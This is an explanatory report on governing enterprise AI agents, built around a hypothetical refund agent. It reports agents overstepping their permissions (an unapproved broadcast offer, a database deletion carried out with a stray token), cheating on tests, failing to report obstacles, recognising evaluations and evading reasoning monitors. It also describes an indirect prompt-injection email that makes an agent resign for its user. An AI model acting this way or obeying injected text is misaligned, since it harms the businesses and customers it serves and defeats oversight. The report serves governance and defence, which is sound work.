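# Governance frameworks for enterprise AI agents and the place of adversarial evaluation in them

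## What an enterprise AI agent is and what a framework must govern

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and take actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. Companies now let agents answer customers, change records, write code and pay out money. A governance framework is the set of rules, roles, controls, records and tests that an organisation uses to manage its agents. These tests include adversarial evaluation, or red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an agent or its safeguards fail.

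There is no settled line between agents and other software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents by features that most of them share, namely some independent planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a user's goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA), instead describes how an agent is built, typically from at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. The two descriptions cover much the same systems, and neither sets a sharp boundary. A program that uses a model once to check whether an email is a complaint, and then follows fixed code, does hardly any planning, while one that lets the model choose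 which record to open next does some. According to IMDA, most company systems mix fixed rules with some freedom of this sort.

### How an agent works

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent that reads 10,000 customer emails a month, looks up the related orders and issues refunds. An in-house team built the agent using a bought model on a bought cloud platform. The company that trains and supplies the model is the model provider. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority, and it would still be the deployer if it had bought the agent ready-made.

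When an email arrives, the team's program assembles a text for the model from the instructions (the agent's role, the refund rules and what it must not do), the email, and anything useful from memory, such as notes on the customer's earlier messages. The model returns more text, which may be a plan or a request to use a tool, for instance to fetch an order by its number. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the case as closed.

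In this loop, the model only produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. The model itself never accesses the order database or moves money. Many of the controls apply between the model's request and the resulting action. A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects an unwanted action. IMDA describes three sorts that matter most for agents: access controls, which limit what the agent can see, use or change; guardrails, which monitor its behaviour and can catch a forbidden step; and human approvals. Logs record what the agent did. Larger systems add agents that call other agents as tools, and protocols, which are standard formats for communication between them.

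Two properties fix how much an agent can do. Its action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal, without instructions or approval for each step. It is easy to run them together as "how powerful the agent is", but they vary separately, as IMDA shows with a software engineering agent in four versions:

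| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files, needs approval to open any one of them, cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to find a fault, cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys new features on its own |

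The agent at the bottom left can pursue a wrong theory of the fault all day without changing the code. The one at the top right could wreck the code, but a person, or a procedure that a person wrote, controls each step. Requiring a manager's signature for refunds likewise leaves the refund tool in the agent's action-space, whereas removing the tool would reduce that space. The signature requirement reduces autonomy by adding an approval checkpoint, a point at which the agent must wait for a human decision.

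Permissions limit an agent more reliably than instructions do, because a missing permission stops an action whatever the model produces, while an instruction works only as far as the model follows it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA therefore prefers approvals that the system enforces to approvals requested only in the prompt. A single tool can also allow more actions than it appears to. A "computer use" agent's only tool is a computer with a browser, but it can do nearly anything a person at the same keyboard could.

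### Why rules for chatbots and ordinary software fall short

Rules for chatbots mostly cover whether their text is accurate, offensive or confidential. A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens, but an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone reads its output.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated workdays with colleagues played by other language models. In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. An offer of a replacement slot is easy to write, but the agent may not make one until the sales manager has agreed in writing. Astra 6.2, the best agent in the study, made the offer without that agreement in two of three runs. In one of those runs it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received the email. A filter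 for offensive or false sentences would have found nothing wrong with that email, because the problem was that the agent did not have permission to send it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two failures from real deployments. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

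Ordinary software also acts, and companies have decades of practice in governing it. Much of that practice assumes that a program that passed a test yesterday will do the same thing today, which is not true of agents. In Barres and colleagues' 100 tasks, each run three times, the best agent solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time, so on about a third of the tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The absolute figures are a poor guide to ordinary office work, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had already failed. The gap between the figures is more informative, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also reports one. Of its 87 repeated tasks, an agent passed 24 at least once and only 12 every time.

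Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of variation by running each task several times, taking the share of successes *p*, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Nine successes in ten give a score of 0.64. An agent that wrongly refuses every refund on a gift card would count as perfectly consistent, but this steady fault is easier to manage than an occasional one because it shows up in testing and the team can route gift cards to a person. If a fault occurs in one run in ten, a single test will miss it nine times out of ten, and three tests will all miss it nearly three times out of four (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). At 10,000 emails a month, an error in just one email in a hundred means 100 wrong decisions.

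Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their study covered natural variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks.

Attacks matter because outside text can redirect an agent. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in data that the agent will read, which requires no access to the agent itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates this on the company's own browser agent. An attacker sends the user an email with instructions to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its contents as an order, and resigns on the user's behalf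 instead of writing the reply.

This resembles SQL injection, an old problem in software security, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent that with a "parameterised query", which makes the database treat whatever arrives in the field as data and never execute it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that models have no equivalent. A model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, or piece of a word, and nothing inside it separates the company's instructions from a stranger's email. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the email as data or training the model to give instructions priority. Blocking known phrases helps less, because an attacker can reword an attack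 endlessly.

OpenAI has since trained its agent against such attacks, but it also thinks a complete solution is unlikely. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection.

David C concludes that designers should assume a successful attacker can directly use any tool the model can call. In the retailer's case, anyone with an email account can send text to a model that can issue refunds. Its team should therefore work out what a thief could do with the refund tool and limit the tool accordingly. A named person then has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk left after controls are in place. David C suggests that if the business cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

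The older rules still apply because agents are software. IMDA points out that they inherit the weaknesses of software as well as those of language models. The retailer still needs passwords, backups and code review, but it lacks a way to govern a single system that takes actions, varies in its behavior and reads mail from strangers.

### What counts as a governance framework

"Framework" can mean either one organisation's own arrangement for its agents or a published model that many organisations can adapt. Either way, it differs from a law, a technical standard, a company policy and a control, although the same rule can appear in all of them. For example, the retailer might require a manager's approval for refunds above 100 euros.

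The sentence in the staff handbook is a company policy, which tells people what the company wants but can't stop a payment by itself. The code that holds any payment above 100 euros until a manager approves it is a control. A technical standard is a published specification that an outsider can check a product or an organisation against. It might require human approval for high-impact actions, but it would not set the 100-euro limit. A law might also require human oversight, and it would bind the retailer whether or not the retailer had agreed to it.

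The framework connects these pieces by specifying who set the 100-euro limit, who may raise it, which managers may approve payments above it, where their approvals are recorded, and who regularly tries to get a larger payment past the check. A company can have the policy and the control but still lack the framework. In that case, usually nobody can say who is responsible for the limit or when anyone last tried to get around it.

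The best-known documents in the field are different kinds of thing, and people often list them together as if a company could pick one:

- The EU AI Act is a law, with requirements that rise with the risk of a system.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe as requirements for an organisation's AI management system.
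- AIUC-1 is a private standard written for AI agents, against which companies can seek certification.
- NIST's agent work consists of research and voluntary guidelines meant to feed industry-led standards, as NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out.

The last of these is still changing. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second part of a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation, came out in October. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. These documents use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI", following an executive order of 29 September announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The security agencies CISA and the NSA, with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued joint guidance on adopting agents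 in May (CISA, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues argue that the established frameworks set objectives and requirements but don't explain how to govern an agent while it runs, and above all how to give it more freedom over time. They propose four stages. An agent first only makes recommendations, then works jointly with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally acts with wide freedom within limits that others can audit. It moves to the next stage when its record justifies it. They illustrate this with a hypothetical customer service email agent, similar to the retailer's, but offer no results from a deployment. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that companies that follow it have fewer accidents.

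### Singapore's framework and the refund agent

Singapore's government launched its framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital development ministry's statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises deploying agents. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with an update on 5 June, after more than 60 companies had commented. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

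IMDA arranges the advice in four dimensions. An organisation should first assess and bound the risks by choosing suitable uses and limiting the agent's tools and permissions. It should make humans meaningfully accountable, with clear responsibilities and approval checkpoints that people do not just click through. It should put technical controls and processes in place, test the agent before launch and monitor it afterwards. It should also enable end-users to act responsibly by telling them what the agent can do and training those who work with it. If monitoring reveals an anomaly, the organisation should return to its risk assessment.

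That assessment treats risk as a function of the impact and likelihood of harm. IMDA gives a non-exhaustive list of five factors for each. Access to external systems appears in both lists because an agent can cause damage through those systems and be attacked through them.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact* | | |
| Domain and use case | Little tolerance for error; critical business processes | Errors cost money directly |
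| Sensitive data | Personal or confidential data, especially with lasting memory | Customers' messages and order histories |
| External systems | Data can leak to outsiders, or the agent can disrupt their systems | Refunds leave the company |
| Scope of actions | Writing as well as reading; many tools | Few tools, but one of them pays out |
| Reversibility | Actions that are hard to undo | Money is hard to recover once a customer has it |
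| *Likelihood* | | |
| Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | Depends on the in-house team's design |
| Task complexity | Many steps; fine judgement at each | Simple for a lost parcel, harder for a disputed fault |
| External systems | Contact with untrusted data | Every customer email comes from outside |
| External provider | Less visibility and control | Bought model and platform, in-house agent |
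| System complexity | Several agents, feedback loops | One agent |

The retailer can change some of these factors but not others. The agent has to read strangers' emails to do its job, but the retailer's team can decide the size of a refund, the number of tools and how freely the agent chooses its steps. The table lists the factors separately, so it doesn't show how they interact. Untrusted email would matter much less if the agent could only read, and the refund tool would matter less if only staff could write to the agent. Because the danger comes from the path between the email and the refund tool, IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out the specific sequences by which an attacker could succeed, and "taint tracing", which follows untrusted data through the system to see where it can end up.

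The factors carry no weights, so each organisation has to decide how to apply them. One of IMDA's case studies shows how the automation company Dayos did so for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

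The scheme is clear, but its weakness is the word "reversible". Dayos counts everything in the first group as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted to the wrong person, but nobody can take back what that person has already read. The retailer would make the same mistake if it treated refunds as reversible because it can always ask for the money back.

### The questions a framework must answer

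Suppose the refund agent refunds a customer 80 euros for a coat that the customer never returns. The amount was below the limit, so no manager saw the refund. The finance department wants to know what happened.

The retailer will first ask whether the refund was allowed. To answer, it needs a behavioural standard, which states what the agent must, may and must not do, exactly enough to judge an action by. "Refund only after the warehouse has scanned the return" is exact enough to settle the question, unlike "Treat customers fairly". The retailer will then ask about authority, including whose account the agent used to pay, what its permissions covered and who had granted them.

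Someone must also answer for the 80-euro refund, and for the next hundred cases like it. The retailer deployed the agent, its own team built it, and the agent runs on two purchased products. None of the parties involved can argue convincingly about who was responsible without an audit record, which is protected evidence that lets an outsider reconstruct what the agent did and on whose authority. A log that shows only "refund issued, 80 euros" would not show whether the agent misread the rule, the warehouse system returned false information, or the customer's email contained a hidden instruction.

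Finally, finance will want to know how the retailer tested the agent. A trial on a few honest emails would have shown only that the agent can process a return. Finance will also ask whether anyone tried to get a refund without sending back a coat, how many times they tried, and who reviewed the results and approved the launch.

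## Behavioural standards and how well agents keep to them

Finance can judge the 80-euro refund only against a behavioural standard that the retailer wrote down before the agent made the payment. Two people who judge the same action against that standard should reach the same verdict.

Goals, value statements and permissions can all be mistaken for standards. "Answer 90% of refund requests within a day" is a goal, and an agent could meet it by paying everyone who asks. "Treat customers fairly" is a value statement, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the coat refund was fair. A permission sets what the agent's account can do. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, a review of 24 sources on evaluating and governing agents, separate what should happen from what may happen now. The refund agent's account can pay 80 euros on any order, including the one whose coat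 never came back, so a permitted payment can still break the standard. A permission can also delay a payment that the standard requires. If a customer returns a 140-euro coat, the standard entitles her to her money, but the agent's account can't pay it until a manager approves.

The standard is also separate from the instructions the model receives. The retailer's team writes those instructions to make the agent keep to the standard, but it may leave out a rule or word one badly. If the agent then refunds a coat that was never returned, the refund is still wrong, and the team knows it has to fix the instructions. A company whose only standard is the prompt can't call the refund wrong if the prompt left out the rule, because nothing else prohibited it.

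### Four layers of rules, and which one wins

The retailer's rules are one of four layers that apply to the agent. The model provider publishes a code describing how its model should behave. The provider also has a usage policy, which limits what customers may do with the model. The retailer adds its rules for refunds, and the people who use the agent give it instructions.

Microsoft has two codes of conduct with similar names that are easy to confuse. The Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct is a usage policy for customers of Microsoft's AI services, and a company that put a model to a prohibited use would breach it. The Humanist AI Code of Conduct is a 37-page draft that Revell (2026) reported on in September in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It describes how Microsoft's own models should behave, so a model would depart from it by hiding its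 actions from an auditor.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's code of behaviour for its models, gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two of them conflict. Hard rules come first, and neither users nor developers (those who build on OpenAI's models) can override them. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping to cause catastrophic or physical harm. Developers' instructions come next, then users' instructions, then many of OpenAI's defaults, which are its best guess at what people want when they haven't said.

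Whether a provider's code overrides a user's request therefore depends on which part of the code applies. If a user asks for help with making a bomb, the model should follow the hard rule and refuse. If a user asks the model to make fun of him, his request overrides the default against abuse. Some defaults are also easier to change than others. The model can adapt its tone to the context without being asked, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so that the change is visible.

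This order settles most of the refund agent's conflicts. If a customer demands 300 euros at once, the agent follows the retailer's rule that a manager must approve any refund above 100 euros. It also follows the retailer's preference for formal letters over the provider's default style. But if the retailer told the agent to break the law, the provider's hard rules should prevail.

The retailer's agent is there to handle refund requests, but a customer's email announcing that the refund limit has risen to 500 euros is only a claim by a stranger. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), Microsoft's draft gives tool outputs, files, web pages and exchanges with other AI systems no authority by default. The retailer can adopt the same principle. Customers may ask for refunds and supply facts for the agent to check, but nothing in an email can change a rule.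 Writing this down doesn't stop prompt injection, which works when a model fails to respect the order of authority, but it does let the retailer say that the resulting payment was a violation.

The usage policy is not part of this order because it binds the retailer and doesn't steer the model. The model may readily do something the policy forbids, which would put the retailer in breach of the policy. The law is not part of the order either. Hennis points out that Microsoft's hierarchy doesn't change legal or contractual obligations. A refund rule that violates consumer law is still illegal, even though it outranks the customer's request in the model's instructions.

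### How three provider codes compare

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all rank their own rules above the deployer's, and the deployer's rules generally above the user's wishes. They differ more on what a model should do when it meets an obstacle. The table draws on OpenAI's account from March 2026, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft's September draft. OpenAI's entry on shutdown comes from its earlier *Model Spec* (2025).

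| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers' powers | Can change defaults but not hard rules | Can adjust and restrict the model's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, but can't turn it against its users | Their policies rank below the code and above users' preferences |
| Accepting shutdown | The model must not pursue evading shutdown as an aim of its own | The model may object openly but must not resist | The model must never resist, and needs renewed authorisation to continue past an agreed stopping point |
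| Failing a task | Hard rules always hold; the model weighs side effects against finishing the task | The model should report that it can't do the task rather than get around a safeguard | The model must fail if success would meaningfully violate the code |
| Used in training | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

If the refund agent misreads a price list and starts paying customers double, the team will want to stop it partway through the queue. Under all three codes, the model should accept this. The retailer should still put the stop switch in ordinary software, where it works whatever the model does.

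The row on failing a task affects daily work more. Microsoft's clause is the firmest, but it protects Microsoft's code, and the 100-euro limit is in the retailer's rules. An agent that ignored the limit would be disregarding the second tier of the chain of command, which presumably counts as a violation, but the word "meaningfully" leaves room to argue about a payment of 104 euros. For side effects, OpenAI gives its models a list of considerations rather than a firm rule. They should keep actions proportionate, prefer reversible ones and avoid bad surprises, while also trying to finish quickly and effectively. That is sensible guidance for a coding assistant deciding whether to tidy up some files, but the retailer has to set a firmer rule for an agent that pays out money.

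Training a model to follow a code influences its behaviour but doesn't guarantee that it will comply. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for up to three months ahead and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation users create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

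Microsoft said in September that it was not using its draft in training. It planned a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide models from 2027. The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, so it does not apply when a retailer runs another provider's model on Microsoft's cloud. Hennis recommends that buyers treat the document as evidence and not as a control. The draft describes some behaviours precisely enough to test, such as stopping at the agreed point, so a buyer can compare what the model does with what Microsoft says it should do.

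### Writing rules that someone can test

A refund policy written for staff usually relies on their common sense. To make it testable, the retailer can split each rule into four parts: the condition that triggers it, the action it requires, the action it forbids and what the agent must report. Here are three vague rules rewritten this way.

| Vague rule | Condition | Required action | Forbidden action | Duty to report |
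|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund genuine returns" | A customer asks for money back on a returned item | Look up the warehouse scan; if it exists, refund the price paid to the original payment method | Paying without a scan, whatever photo or explanation the customer sends | Note the scan number with the refund |
| "Be careful with large refunds" | The refund would bring the total for the order above 100 euros | Send the amount and reason to a manager and wait | Paying before approval; splitting the sum into smaller payments | List all earlier refunds on the order |
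| "Use common sense if a system is down" | The warehouse system gives no answer, or one that contradicts the order | Leave the case open and pass it to staff | Treating a missing answer as a scan; telling the customer that the money is on its way | State which lookup failed and when |

The second rule shows why the forbidden action needs its own column. An agent told only to get approval for refunds above 100 euros could make two payments of 60 without approval and still follow the rule. Counting the total refunded on the order prevents this. Testers can check this by setting up an order with one earlier refund of 50 euros and having the customer ask for another 51. OpenAI illustrates its own rules with similar short examples near a decision boundary, usually pairing a compliant answer with a non-compliant one.

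A tester can turn each row directly into a test. For the first, the tester creates an order with no scan and writes an angry email with a photo of a parcel and a threat to leave a bad review. The agent passes if it makes no payment. For the third, the tester switches off the copy of the warehouse system and checks whether the agent's note mentions the failed lookup.

An exact rule can still be wrong. If the courier loses a returned coat, the warehouse will never scan it, and an agent following the first rule would keep refusing the customer. The retailer has to add a case for lost returns, perhaps by referring them to staff with the courier's tracking number. It will probably find several such omissions when it starts writing tests, which is a good reason to write the tests early.

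Some rules resist this treatment. Koch and Wellbrock propose four questions for deciding where a requirement belongs:

- Can the software observe the event before it happens or as it happens?
- Is the rule clear enough for software to decide, without too much ambiguity?
- Can anyone intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- If enforcement is imperfect, can someone reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

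If the answers to the first three questions are all yes, the rule is a candidate for automatic enforcement while the agent runs. If any of those answers is no but the fourth is yes, the company should rely mainly on checks after the agent has acted. A person has to judge compliance when it depends on contested values or on context.

The scan rule passes the first three questions easily. The duty to report a failed lookup is harder to check. Software can confirm that a note exists but can less easily judge whether it is candid, so someone at the retailer should read a sample. "Treat customers fairly" fails the second question. It can stay in the handbook as the reason for the other rules, and staff can use it to decide cases the rules don't cover. Koch and Wellbrock derived their questions from existing literature and illustrated them with an invented procurement agent. They ran no experiment,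 so it is unknown whether companies that use the questions end up with better rules.

### What conduct tests have found

A conduct test checks whether an agent keeps to its rules under pressure or temptation, without anyone playing an attacker. The refund agent might get 50 open requests, a target of closing them all by six o'clock and a warehouse system that has stopped responding. An agent that acts honestly will leave all 50 requests open and miss the target.

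*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of conflict in 40 multi-step scenarios, each of which ties the agent's performance to a numerical target. Each scenario has one version in which the agent is ordered to achieve the result and another in which the only pressure comes from the target. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. When asked about the same actions separately, the models often classed them as unethical.

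Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, so the rates are a poor guide to how the models a company would buy today behave. The design is still useful because failures in the two versions call for different fixes. If the refund agent pays without scans only when a manager tells it to clear the queue at any cost, the retailer should look at who can give it such orders. If the agent pays without scans just to meet its target, the retailer may need to change the target or the model.

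Current models also differ widely in how often they cheat on tasks. The security company Gray Swan measures this across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model, in 62.8%. A company that chose between these models on price and speed alone could pick one that cheats dozens of times as often as another in these tests.

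The figures are better for comparing models than for predicting mistakes at the retailer. Test designers choose scenarios that invite cheating, and most refund requests don't, so a rate of 0.8% in tests doesn't imply 80 bad refunds a month from 10,000 emails. An average can also hide a high rate of cheating in one scenario. If each of the 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, an overall rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario resembled a broken warehouse system, the agent might cheat much more often than 0.8% of the time when the retailer's system failed.

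Results also depend on which rule is being tested. In Barres and colleagues' simulated television station, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests offered an advertiser a new slot without the sales manager's agreement. That was a single task, but it suggests that an agent that is very unlikely to cheat can still overlook a colleague's right to decide.

Failure to report is another kind of misconduct, and tests that look only at actions can miss it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most of its other alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. At the retailer, such an agent might correctly hold back a refund when the warehouse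 system fails, then close the case with a note that implies nothing went wrong. The customer gets no money, and no member of staff knows why. The third rule includes a duty to report for this reason, and a tester has to score reporting separately from the payment.

Testers should also judge what an agent does through its tools, as well as what it writes. Koch and Wellbrock cite *Mind the GAP*, a study showing that a model may refuse a request in text but still carry it out through tool calls. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it can't refund an unreturned coat but still send the payment request, and a tester who read only the reply would pass the agent.

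Providers also test models against their own codes. With its March account, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many statements in the Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. Scores improved broadly over successive models, though a small part of the gain came from measuring older models against rules written after them. A company that revises its standard between two tests could see the same effect. The retailer can't use these scenarios to predict how the agent will handle a missing warehouse scan, because the Spec has no rule for that.

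### Whether a well-trained model makes the deployer's rules unnecessary

If the best models rarely cheat, a company might reasonably wonder why it should write a standard. A capable model already knows what refunds and fraud are, and that managers want to be told about large payments. Some written rules have become unnecessary. For example, OpenAI once advised its models to show their work before answering problems that needed calculation, but its newer models learn to do this in training.

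*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), a set of experiments on older Claude models, offers the best evidence for optimism. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Good conduct can therefore carry over from one setting to a very different one.

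In the same experiments, training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. A company that adjusts its agent until it passes a fixed list of cases may likewise improve only its score on that list, so the retailer should keep some test cases away from the people who tune the agent. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

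These findings are compatible. Some training methods carry over well on some tests, but nobody can yet assume that a given method will do so in a given company's work. Even if training carried over perfectly, the retailer would still need its standard, because much of the standard is information rather than ethics. A model with good character would still need to be told that the limit is 100 euros and that this warehouse scans a parcel on arrival. OpenAI similarly says that a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about the safeguards outside it.

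The retailer also has to make policy choices that the model's intelligence doesn't settle. It may accept some losses to dishonest customers so that honest ones get their refunds quickly, or accept slower refunds to reduce those losses. Either policy is defensible. If the retailer doesn't choose, the model's behaviour will in effect set the policy, perhaps differently in different cases, and finance will have no standard to judge the results by.

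There is some direct evidence that a deployer's instructions still affect how the newest models behave. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced how often its models failed to report obstacles, so the models were evidently able to report them. This was one product, and OpenAI both wrote the instructions and trained the models, so another company shouldn't expect the same effect without testing its own wording.

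The optimistic claim is right only in that good training can make the standard shorter. The retailer doesn't need to explain at length why lying is wrong, and a prompt would be unlikely to make the agent honest if the provider's training had not. The retailer can concentrate on its limits, its exceptions and the cases in which the agent should stop and ask. It then has to test whether the agent keeps to them.

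### When a model recognises the test

In a conduct test, the tester watches an agent in an artificial situation and infers what it will do in a real one, which works only if the agent behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would at work. A model might also behave worse, breaking a rule because it treats the situation as a game in which nobody can lose money.

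This is a practical concern with current models. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the problem harder to measure, because testers often look for signs of recognition in that reasoning.

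Suppose that an agent never cheats when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *r* of the test runs. If the measured cheating rate is *m*, the rate in the runs that it took for real is *m*/(1 − *r*). With a measured rate of 0.8%, that rate would be 1.6% if the agent recognised half the runs, and 8% if it recognised nine out of ten, which is as high as the rate that Gray Swan measured for Gemini 4 Neon. These values of *r* are invented, and a model may still cheat when it recognises a test. But a tester who doesn't know *r* can't rule out that a low measured rate is partly due to the agent recognising tests.

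When an agent recognises that it is being tested, a bad result loses less of its value than a good one. If the refund agent pays for unreturned coats in a test, the retailer has found a situation in which the agent does so, even if the retailer is unsure how often this would happen with real customers. If the agent keeps the rule, it may have done so only because someone seemed to be watching.

The retailer can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise. An order numbered 12345 from a customer called Test User reveals the test, as does an email that reads like an exam question. The team can reuse old customer emails, changing the personal details but keeping the spelling mistakes and irrelevant complaints, and mix the tempting cases in with many ordinary ones. It can also compare the test results with a sample of real refunds that staff have checked against the warehouse records. If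 the agent never pays a refund without a scan in testing but does so in one real case in 200, the team should rely on the result from the real cases.

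## Authority: identity, permissions and human approval

Finance also wanted to know whose account the agent used for the 80-euro refund, what its permissions covered and who had granted them. To answer, the retailer has to distinguish between what the agent can do, what it may do and whom it acts for, which people often confuse. An agent can do anything that would succeed if it tried. It may do only what someone with the right to decide has allowed. The person or department it acts for determines whose rights it can use and who is accountable for the result.

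The refund agent's account could issue a refund for the unreturned coat, but the retailer had permitted the agent to refund only returned goods. The agent acts for the customer service department, not for the customer who writes to it.

Account permissions are supposed to limit an agent to the actions it is authorized to take. They fail when an agent has access that nobody remembers granting.

### The agent that deleted a company's database

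PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's database of customers' live bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. For that it needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also wiped out the backups, which were stored in the same volume. The next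 morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging for PocketOS, and nobody had asked it to fix the login problem. Nobody had given it permission to delete anything in production either, but the token made the deletion possible.

Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware confirmed in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. He writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

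A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion. But if Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, he needed a production token, and the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token that can only change domains fits this case best. A delay would also have helped. Railway already held deletions made in its dashboard for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but it carried out deletion requests from programs immediately. It has since extended the delay to those requests.

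### An identity for each agent

If the refund agent logged in as the customer service manager, the records would show that she had issued the refund for the coat, and blocking the agent would lock her out as well. IMDA therefore recommends that every agent have a unique identity that it can prove with a cryptographic key, and that the company tie this identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. If the company chooses a supervising agent, people still have to be accountable for that supervisor.

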